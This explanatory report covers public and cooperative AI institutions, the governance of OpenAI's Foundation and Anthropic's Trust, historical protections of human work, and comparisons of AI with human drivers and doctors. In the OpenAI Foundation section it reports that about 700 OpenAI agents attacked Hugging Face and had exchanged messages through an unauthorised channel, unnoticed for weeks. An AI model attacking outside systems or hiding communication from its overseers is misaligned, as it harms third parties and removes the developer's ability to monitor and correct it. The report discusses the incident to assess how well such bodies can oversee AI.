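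If a few providers are unavoidable, governments can regulate them as utilities or build public alternatives. A utility regulator usually limits prices, requires the company to serve everyone on reasonable terms and inspects its accounts. This works best for products that change slowly, such as water. If an AI regulator took a year to approve a price, the model would probably have been replaced by then. If the regulator based prices on what the company had invested, the company would also have a reason to build more data centres than it needed. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified this problem in utilities in 1962.

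Regulators can also end up protecting the company they regulate. For decades, AT&T ran most of America's telephone system as a regulated monopoly and prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The federal regulator sided with AT&T in 1955, and a court overturned the decision the next year.

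Still, utility regulation can give people influence that competition doesn't, because they don't have to be customers to use it. In November 2025, after several increases in electricity prices, voters in Georgia replaced two members of the elected commission that regulates the state's main power company. If voters elected an AI regulator the same way, a claims clerk could vote on who set the terms for the AI software her employer had bought.

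## Building public and cooperative AI institutions

If AI companies are hard to break up or regulate, governments and users can own some AI themselves, or try to get a say in how private companies run theirs. People use the term "public AI" for at least four arrangements, which give very different people the power to refuse a decision.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Who can refuse a decision |
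|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | Taxpayers | Governments | Officials who allocate computing time, and legislators who approve the budget |
| Publicly built models | Taxpayers, usually through universities | Universities and the governments that oversee them | The developers, and users who keep their own copy and decline an update |
| Cooperatives | Members and customers | Members, by vote | Members, at a general meeting |
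| Private companies with some public say | Investors and customers | Shareholders, founders, or a trust or foundation | The company's directors, and sometimes a trust or foundation |

### Switzerland's public model

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of language models that anyone may copy, run and modify. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training the models on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also published their code and data preparation method, so outsiders can check how they made the models.

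*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, traces the decision to build Apertus to the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips. Training used up to 4,096 of them. The board that oversees the federal universities gave the wider research programme 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028. The Swiss government appoints that board, so voters have some indirect influence over the project. Swisscom, a mostly state-owned telecoms company, offers Apertus to business customers.

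On tests in many languages, the larger Apertus model rivalled or beat some models whose makers keep their training data secret. It was much weaker than the best commercial models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 80 times as many, to train Grok 4, which came out two months earlier.

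The gap in what the models can do is now even wider. The first version of Apertus handles only text. By July 2026, OpenAI's models could combine software flaws well enough to break into another company's servers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups.

Apertus can still preserve some influence. A city that uses it to sort letters can keep its copy, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise the price. But the city gains bargaining power with suppliers only for tasks that Apertus does well enough, and it needs its own machines and staff to run the model.

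### Computing power in Europe and California

The European Union and participating countries jointly fund and govern a network of supercomputers called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 advanced chips and cost about €500 million. By that October, EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical help to researchers and start-ups. Researchers used EuroHPC's machine in Barcelona to train EuroLLM, a language model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

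The European Commission wants to add as many as five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and plans a €20 billion fund for them. By comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Officials decide which start-ups get time on public computers, but the public has no say over the resulting models unless the contracts provide for one. A start-up could train its model on public computers and then sell itself to a large American company. In return for access, governments could require start-ups to publish their models or give public bodies a permanent licence to use them.

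California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI that has not yet been built. A 14-member consortium is supposed to design it. The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight members, from universities, laboratories and the technology sector, and legislative leaders appoint six from unions and other affected groups.

The bill creates this consortium only "upon appropriation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a university group that supports the project, reported in May 2026 that no money had yet been appropriated. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report on CalCompute's costs and governance by 1 January 2027. A private group has asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to write the report itself.

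### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

Transkribus, an AI service that transcribes historical manuscripts, belongs to some of its users. It began as a research project with €8.2 million of EU money, and READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, has run it since 2019. The cooperative has more than 200 members in about 30 countries, mainly archives, libraries and universities. European cooperative law gives each member one vote by default, however many shares it owns, so a member archive that dislikes a price increase can vote against it or leave.

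The cooperative has lasted, but it had public money at the start and offers a narrow product. General language models now threaten even that niche. In 2024, the historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested such models on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found that the models made fewer errors than Transkribus. The members could build their service on one of those models, but then they would depend on its supplier.

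### Asking the public to write the rules

Most people will never own an AI model, so some companies have asked them how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants helped write a "constitution", the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They could submit statements and vote on one another's, and they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

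The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution that shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. They trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic had no obligation to use the result and kept its own constitution, though it later added a principle from the experiment about respecting disability rights.

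OpenAI ran a larger comparison in 2025, when it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions. It changed some of its rules for models where they conflicted with the public's preferences. OpenAI alone decided to reject other changes, including one that would have allowed more tailored political content, though that refusal may have been wise.

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, with 60 people meeting over three weekends. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University had more than 1,500 people in four countries discuss chatbots in a similar way. Neither the Belgian government nor Meta had to follow the conclusions.

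Companies have been more willing to act on advice about charity. After consulting the public, OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission recommended a fund for community organisations, and the company launched one without giving up any control over its models.

Belgium's small German-speaking region gives citizens' assemblies a stronger role in its own politics. Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens has chosen topics for randomly selected assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and explain any that it rejects. A legislature could require large AI developers to discuss an assembly's recommendations too, leaving them free to reject any that they are willing to defend rejecting in public.

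### What the OpenAI Foundation can stop

Some companies have given an outside body legal power over their directors. This is stronger than a right to be consulted, but it can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

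The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out its powers. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26 percent stake.

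The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not published the details.

The July break-in is less reassuring. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own. They had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The harm also happened during testing, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented it. To prevent such an incident, the committee would have to supervise how OpenAI develops its models, which the memorandum also allows.

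The OpenAI Foundation could afford to pay for inspectors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports its holdings at the end of 2025. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.03 percent of those holdings.

Independence is harder to secure. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, lists 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September and also serves on the committee.

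The public can best influence this structure through California's attorney general, whom voters elect. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its own rights. The memorandum provides no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

### What Anthropic's Trust can stop

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

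The Trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. By not filling the seat, the Trust lost its working majority, because it was left with three of the six remaining directors and the chief executive could break a tie.

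loops adds that the Trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors can block them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

OpenAI's Foundation thus has clearer power over releases and a better record of using it, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's profits. But the founders helped select the first trustees, trustees choose their own successors, and the public has no vote in either body.

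### Myerson's case for local politics

Both structures leave the power to refuse with a small group at the top of a very large organisation. Roger Myerson, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize, expects AI to make such organisations more common.

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to work in person. Motors replaced muscle, and electricity carried information to people who could use it. Large organisations then needed many more educated people to process that information, and Myerson suggests that this growing middle class helped democracy to spread. AI can replace networkers, so companies and ministries could grow while fewer people direct them, and many of the remaining jobs would involve looking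 after things locally.

In response, Myerson proposes strengthening the local foundations of political institutions, drawing on his earlier work. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), he argues that a stable state needs local investors who trust it to protect them, and so needs working local politics. He has also long argued that local elections produce credible national candidates, because a mayor who has run a city well can challenge a president. If a few officials with AI could run every national ministry, independent mayors would still have their own staff, budgets and voters.

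The argument has weak points. Caretaking jobs are safe only until robots can do them. A single large employer can dominate a town council more easily than it can a parliament. A town that loses its office jobs also loses tax revenue, and may then depend on the national government it is supposed to resist. Local governments would therefore need income that national politicians can't easily withhold, such as a guaranteed share of national taxes.

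### Capture, money and speed

Local control would also reduce the risk that public AI strengthens whoever already runs the state. A government that owned the only model in its schools and offices could change what the model told people about the government. Apertus's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide its answers on controversial topics, and a less scrupulous government could write a charter that served its own interests. Because Apertus's developers published their methods, outsiders have a chance of noticing such changes, and a city with its own copy can refuse them. But a minister could still cut the budget of a university whose model gave unwelcome answers.

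For now, democracies are more likely to underfund public AI, as California has done, than to abuse it. Funding it for several years at a time would help with both problems, because researchers could plan ahead and ministers would have fewer chances to punish them by cutting their funding.

Slow decisions do more damage to public bodies that build AI than to those that oversee it. A builder that takes three months to approve a computer may get an obsolete one, whereas an overseer with the power to halt a release can keep the model unreleased while it deliberates. A government with little money could therefore gain more influence by paying for inspectors with that power than by trying to match the leading models. It could still run a modest public model for essential services.

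## What earlier protections of human work achieved

Governments and unions protected human work from machines long before AI. Most wanted to protect wages, small businesses or road safety, and any effect on human influence was incidental. Their experience is still the best evidence of how long such protection can last, what it costs and what the protected people have left when it ends.

### Elizabeth I and the knitting machine

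In a popular story, a clergyman named William Lee showed Elizabeth I a knitting machine in 1589, and she refused him a patent because the machine would put her poor subjects out of work. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces the queen's words to an 1831 book by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate the stocking trade. Henson relied partly on old stocking makers who had learned their trade more than a century after the supposed meeting. The first record of Lee is a partnership agreement from June 1600, according to Costume Historian (2024). Science Museum Group's *William Lee* finds no clear evidence that he was a clergyman.

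The story is also a poor example of a government stopping a machine. In Henson's account, the queen objected partly to the monopoly a patent would have given Lee. Refusing the patent left other people free to copy the machine, and it soon became common in London and Nottinghamshire.

### Britain's textile laws and machine-breaking

Cloth finishers' own organisation protected their work better than the law did. In 1552 Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, which finishers otherwise did by hand. The ban remained law for 257 years, but by the late eighteenth century clothiers in Gloucestershire were using gig mills openly. In Wiltshire and around Leeds, finishers kept most gig mills out by refusing to work with them and threatening their owners. EBSCO also credits skilled workers and small workshop owners with blocking the machines.

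Yorkshire's croppers cut the raised nap of cloth with hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds, according to Murray State University. When cloth workers asked for the old laws to be enforced, Parliament suspended them in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Enforcement might not have saved the croppers. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, notes that the shearing frame, which replaced their shears, was a new invention and therefore outside Parliament's inquiry into the existing rules. In 1817, croppers told Parliament that 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 shearmen had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

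The Luddites of Nottinghamshire broke wide stocking frames, which were not new, because employers used them to make cheap stockings with less skilled labour. *‘Engines of Mischief’* (Randall, 2006) recounts that a crowd broke fifty frames at the village of Arnold in March 1811. Two weeks later, local hosiers recommended paying the old rates for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held for the summer, then collapsed as trade worsened.

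The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase Griffin discusses in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Workers had few lawful alternatives, because the Combination Act of 1800 restricted their right to organise until 1824. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by transportation in 1788 and by death in 1812. According to Atlas Obscura, the authorities hanged dozens of Luddites.

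Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots. Hobsbawm and George Rudé later concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Threshing by hand gave labourers winter work, and wages were so low that a machine saved farmers little. The labourers had delayed one machine, but they gained no lasting say over later ones. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

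### Compulsory crews on roads and railways

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a steam-powered road vehicle. One had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people with horses and signal the driver to stop if necessary. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

Supporters of Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 were mainly worried about frightened horses and damaged roads, and petrol cars did not exist for its first twenty years. People nevertheless often cite it as a law to protect jobs, or blame it for holding back British carmakers. It did make steam haulage slower and more expensive, which helped businesses that used horses. Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from needing a person to walk ahead of them. By then wealthy motorists wanted the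 rule gone, and the walkers had no union to object.

American railway workers were much better organised. In 1907, Arkansas required six people on most long freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Other states passed similar laws. The unions said that larger crews prevented accidents, but air brakes gradually replaced the men who had set brakes by hand on each car, and diesel engines removed the need to shovel coal. By 1959, the railways were claiming that unnecessary workers cost them $500 million a year.

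The jobs still took decades to disappear. Voters repealed California's crew law in 1964 and Washington State's in 1966. Congress meanwhile forced the national dispute over firemen into arbitration, and the arbitrators let railways phase out about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work. Firemen with ten years' service could stay. Most freight trains had crews of two by the 1990s, and in 2024 federal regulators adopted a rule to keep two-person crews on most trains. Railway workers remained powerful enough that Congress imposed a contract in 2022 to prevent a national strike.

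### India's reserved products

From 1967, India allowed only small manufacturers to start making certain products. Officials hoped small factories would employ more people. The list of reserved products grew from 47 to more than 1,000 by 1996, and an expert committee called the selection arbitrary. Large companies that already made a reserved product could continue, but could increase production only if they exported most of their output.

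India began removing products from the list in earnest in 1997 and removed the last ones in 2015. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) used the staggered timing to measure the policy's effects. The study followed about 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007 and compared each factory before and after its product came off the list, using other factories to account for general trends. It also compared districts that depended on reserved products to different degrees.

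Factories below the size limit cut employment by 4.1 percent after their product came off the list, while those above it raised it by 5 percent. Factories that newly entered these markets increased employment by 7.7 percent and output by 26 percent. In a district with average exposure, formal manufacturing employment rose by about 6 percent. Martin and colleagues found no significant change in informal manufacturing, so the new jobs were probably not just existing informal jobs reclassified as formal.

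The policy had therefore protected small factory owners at the expense of workers whom larger factories would have hired. When the size limit no longer applied, existing factories just under it increased their investment most, which suggests that their owners had deliberately kept them small. An AI rule that exempts small companies could also encourage companies to stay small. But the study measured employment and wages, so it does not show whether having many small owners gave ordinary people more political influence. Its result also depends on large factories needing workers. If the new entrants had run on AI, ending the policy might have raised output without raising employment.

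### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. New Jersey's law cites fire safety, but in the usual account, station owners wanted the ban because a competitor named Irving Reingold was letting drivers fill their own tanks at a lower price.

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol probably costs drivers a few cents a gallon. At four cents, someone who buys 500 gallons a year would pay an extra $20, too little to provoke much opposition. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73 percent of New Jersey residents said they preferred having someone else pump their petrol. Oregon allowed self-service statewide in 2023 but still required stations in its more populous counties to offer pumps with attendants. That left New Jersey as the only state with a complete ban.

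The job of gas station attendant has survived in New Jersey for more than 75 years under the state's ban on self-service, but few attendants belong to a union and they have little say over pay or how stations operate. If the state repealed the ban, they could do very little about it.

### The West Coast longshore agreement

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), gave up work rules in return for a share of the savings from machines. The shipping employers bargained through the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA).

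The old rules required far more labour than the work needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) explains that employers usually had to assign eight men to each ship's hatch, four working while four rested. Longshoremen also had to unload cargo that arrived on pallets and stack it again before it went aboard. Union president Harry Bridges and other leaders concluded that they couldn't resist machines forever and should sell these rules while employers would still pay for them.

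Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could introduce labour-saving equipment, end the double handling and use as few as four men in the hold when machines moved the cargo. They agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from an earlier deal, for a total of $29 million. The money would support three main benefits:

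- a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the available work
- early retirement or a lump sum at the normal retirement age
- extra death and disability benefits

The agreement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation. But employers had capped their contribution, so benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. The income guarantee did not cover work lost in a recession, and employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day during a prohibited strike.

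Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts employers' savings from 1960 to 1966 at about $200 million, so the workers' fund received less than 15 cents of each dollar saved. Trade was booming, partly because of the Vietnam War, so few men needed the income guarantee. The fund still had $13 million in 1966, and the union voted to pay each full member $1,200. The next contract raised the retirement payment from $7,920 to $13,000 but dropped the guarantee.

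The guarantee ended just before the work disappeared. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) gives figures on how much containers changed the docks.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 26.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Tons moved per hour | 0.84 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |

Prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, and the labour cost of each hour rose by more than 80 percent after inflation. But total hours worked fell by half, so the total payroll grew slightly less than prices, while the docks handled nearly three times as much cargo. The remaining longshoremen did well, and almost all the other gains went to shipping companies and their customers.

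The union was still strong enough to win the guarantee back. In 1971 and 1972, it closed the coast's ports for 134 days, the longest longshore strike in American history up to then. The settlement guaranteed eligible full members 36 hours' pay a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974). Federal officials then cut the wage increase, and a judge struck down a tax, meant to help fund the guarantee, on containers packed by other workers.

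### Who paid for the longshore deal

Only "present fully registered" men could benefit from the 1960 fund. Below them were the B men, who had regular work on the docks but took the jobs full members didn't want. They received nothing from the fund, and neither did casual workers or men who became full members after 1960. Weir's main charge against Bridges in *B Men and Automation* (1967) is that B men paid dues but couldn't vote, and that the cargo they moved helped pay for older men's retirement.

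Weir was a fierce opponent of Bridges and had lost his own job on the docks, so his account is partisan, but the exclusion is in the agreement itself. In 1963, 82 B men lost their jobs, and Weir reports that more than 80 percent of them were Black. Lim describes the dismissals as without just cause. The men spent 17 years fighting the union and the employers in court. Weir also reports that the accident rate rose by 20 percent in the agreement's first year, and that 42 percent of members voted against renewing it in 1966.

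The 1972 guarantee did include B men, but for only 18 hours a week. People who might have become longshoremen later got nothing, because the union had sold jobs they would otherwise have had. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the docks, objected that "This generation has no right to give away, or sell for money," conditions won by an earlier one.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, took a kinder view in 1979, concluding that the union had fewer members but had avoided layoffs and raised earnings (summarised in Air Freight News, 2023). Both judgements can be right, because the agreement protected existing members but let the number of people with any influence over the docks shrink with each retirement.

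### What helped protections survive

| Protection | How long it lasted | How people avoided it | What the protected people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gig mill ban | 1552–1809 | Ignoring it, then using a machine it didn't cover | Almost nothing once Parliament sided with employers |
| Walker ahead of light road vehicles | 1865–1896 | Sending goods by rail | No organised influence |
| Railway crew laws | Decades, varying by state | Sending goods by lorry | Unions that could threaten a national strike |
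| Indian product reservation | 1967–2015 | Importing, especially after 1991 | Small factories' markets, until the rules ended |
| Self-service petrol bans | New Jersey since 1949; Oregon's full ban until the 2010s | Buying petrol in another state | Jobs, but little bargaining power |
| Longshore agreement | Renewed in 1966, then replaced by new guarantees | Using ports elsewhere | A smaller union that could close the coast |

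Protections lasted longer when customers couldn't easily take their business elsewhere. A driver in the middle of New Jersey won't cross the state line to save a dollar on gas, and cargo bound for California usually has to land on the West Coast. India's small manufacturers lost that advantage when imports arrived. Protections also lasted longer when each customer paid only a little for them. But these are only six cases, and people tend to remember the rules that lasted or caused a fight.

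A local market and a low price can preserve jobs, but workers kept influence only where they were organised. Petrol attendants kept their jobs but had little power, while longshoremen kept a great deal of power even though they gave up thousands of jobs. AI policymakers therefore need to decide whether to protect jobs or influence. The current port and Hollywood contracts are meant to protect both, but they depend on unions, which most workers don't have.

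### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1816, the radical journalist William Cobbett told the Luddites that employers would use the wages they saved to pay other workers. Griffin notes that by 1831 Cobbett was defending hand threshing, partly because labourers would otherwise do useless work while half-starved. His earlier argument did not help a 50-year-old cropper, but it was roughly right about later generations. They could work in factories, on railways or in offices, because each machine did only a few kinds of work and people could move to the rest.

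If AI can do other work too, an employer will spend the wages it saves on more AI. A deal that protects one generation until retirement would then be much less adequate than it was for dockworkers, because the next generation would have nowhere else to gain influence through work. Protections might have to last indefinitely, and few historical ones came close to lasting that long.

Earlier machines also needed operators, which gave the remaining workers more power. By 1977, an hour of longshore work moved more than five times as much cargo as in 1960, so each hour of work withheld in a strike stopped more than five times as much. During the 1971 dispute, about 300 highly skilled "steady men" were important enough to prolong the shutdown in Los Angeles and Long Beach after a court had ordered the ports to reopen. Once AI can drive the cranes, plan the loading and repair the equipment, workers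 can no longer stop the cargo by striking.

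## Counting the costs and testing survival under competition

India's reserved-product rules deprived workers of jobs that larger factories would have offered them. Rules that keep people doing what AI could do may also lead to deaths, because AI now makes fewer dangerous mistakes than people at some tasks. Even if a rule works well, competitors who don't have to follow it may drive out those who do.

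### The price of keeping human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
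| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers estimated the human rates from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They assumed that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported to police, and raised the human injury rate to account for them. They didn't adjust the other two human rates, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

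Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to federal regulators, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The conditions are fairly easy, since none of the five areas gets much snow and, as Quartz (2026) notes, the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped. The figures for human drivers also include drunk drivers and old cars, whereas a law requiring a driver in every taxi would mostly put sober professionals in modern cars. Nobody has good public data on how often those professionals crash. To match Waymo's injury rate, they would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

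Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in 2025 in which a speeding driver hit several vehicles stopped at a light.

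If a full-time taxi driver covers 40,000 miles a year, the miles Waymo's cars have driven would have provided about 6,800 years of work for people. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over that distance, or one extra crash for every eight years of work. Taxi drivers who can strike have some influence over a city, but few voters would accept that many injuries to preserve that influence.

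### AI and doctors

Adam Rodman and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the written records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they gave the model and two doctors the records from three stages of each patient's care. Other doctors then judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At the first stage, when the least information was available, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1 percent of cases and the doctors in 50 to 55.3 percent, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

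Newer models also do well at choosing tests and treatments. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 on tests and 86.6 on initial treatment, while the doctors scored 66.9 and 61.2. Reviewers rated 20.7 percent of the doctors' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7 percent of Opus's and 14 percent of those from Google's Gemini.

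Requiring a doctor to take part in an AI's decisions may not combine the strengths of both. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with AI scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors may have become better at using AI since then. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But the doctors resisted 92 percent of the AI's wrong advice when it had no supporting citation and only 35 percent when it had one.

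A doctor can also mislead the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*) gave 21 versions of AI models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. Expert reasoning raised their accuracy by 20.4 points, although some models may have copied the expert's list, which contained the answer.

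All this evidence comes from written cases, so the AI started from the work of someone who had already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. Consumer products can also perform much worse than the best research results suggest. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. The system recognised strokes, but it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. In some cases of failing breathing, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

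IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel that reviews hundreds of studies and argues that AI may soon care for patients on its own, and do it better than doctors. Many doctors objected. If Emanuel is even partly right, a law requiring a doctor's approval for every diagnosis would harm some patients and make others wait longer and pay more.

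### Who benefits from a required human

Professionals have a financial interest in laws that require their services. In 2013, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that American workers with a compulsory licence earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Some of that premium may reflect better work, but a licence also keeps competitors out, as does a law that requires a licensed human.

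In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had backed the bill. Supporters cited safety, a reasonable concern for a new technology. But the bill would have preserved drivers' jobs whether or not the drivers made the trucks safer, and people who buy the goods the trucks carry would have paid their wages.

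### What average accuracy doesn't measure

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes on different days. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. A low crash rate in ordinary conditions does little to predict that kind of failure.

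Software mistakes can also persist after a repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators have opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that they want to know whether a 2025 software recall worked. School transport officials estimate from surveys that human drivers in America also illegally pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year. A city could deal with failures that affect many cars at once by limiting how many receive an update at the same time and requiring a way to move stalled cars, which would cost less than putting a driver in every car.

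Preserving skills is a stronger reason to keep some people working. Within months of AI's arrival at four Polish clinics, doctors got worse at finding growths without it. But people can keep a skill without handling every case. If human taxi drivers had covered 5 percent of Waymo's miles, the expected result would have been about 42 extra injury crashes, compared with 841 if they had covered all of them.

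The best argument for keeping a human involved is that an institution's policy may itself be wrong, and even a perfectly accurate system would carry it out. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple software to claim that people on welfare had been overpaid. It spread their yearly income evenly across the year, even if their work was irregular. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

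Some employees objected to Robodebt, but their managers ignored them. The case therefore supports giving staff the authority to refuse, as well as keeping them employed. It also suggests that human review is more worth paying for at a welfare agency, which can use its power against the public, than for a program that reads X-rays, which gives a government much less opportunity to do so.

### When human review pays for itself

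Suppose it costs $20 to review a decision and each error costs $1,500. If review prevents errors in 1 percent of cases, it saves an average of $15 per decision, for a net loss of $5. At 2 percent, it saves $30, for a net gain of $10. Review breaks even at 20 ÷ 1,500, or about 1.3 percent.

That percentage has to allow for mistakes that reviewers introduce. In the earlier example, review reduced the errors in 10,000 decisions only from 200 to 178. That reduction would save $3.30 per decision, far less than the $20 each review costs.

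Review is a better investment when the AI can identify doubtful cases. Suppose full review would prevent errors in 1 percent of cases, and four-fifths of those errors are in the fifth of cases that the AI identifies as doubtful. Reviewing only that fifth prevents errors in 4 percent of the cases reviewed, so each $20 review saves $60.

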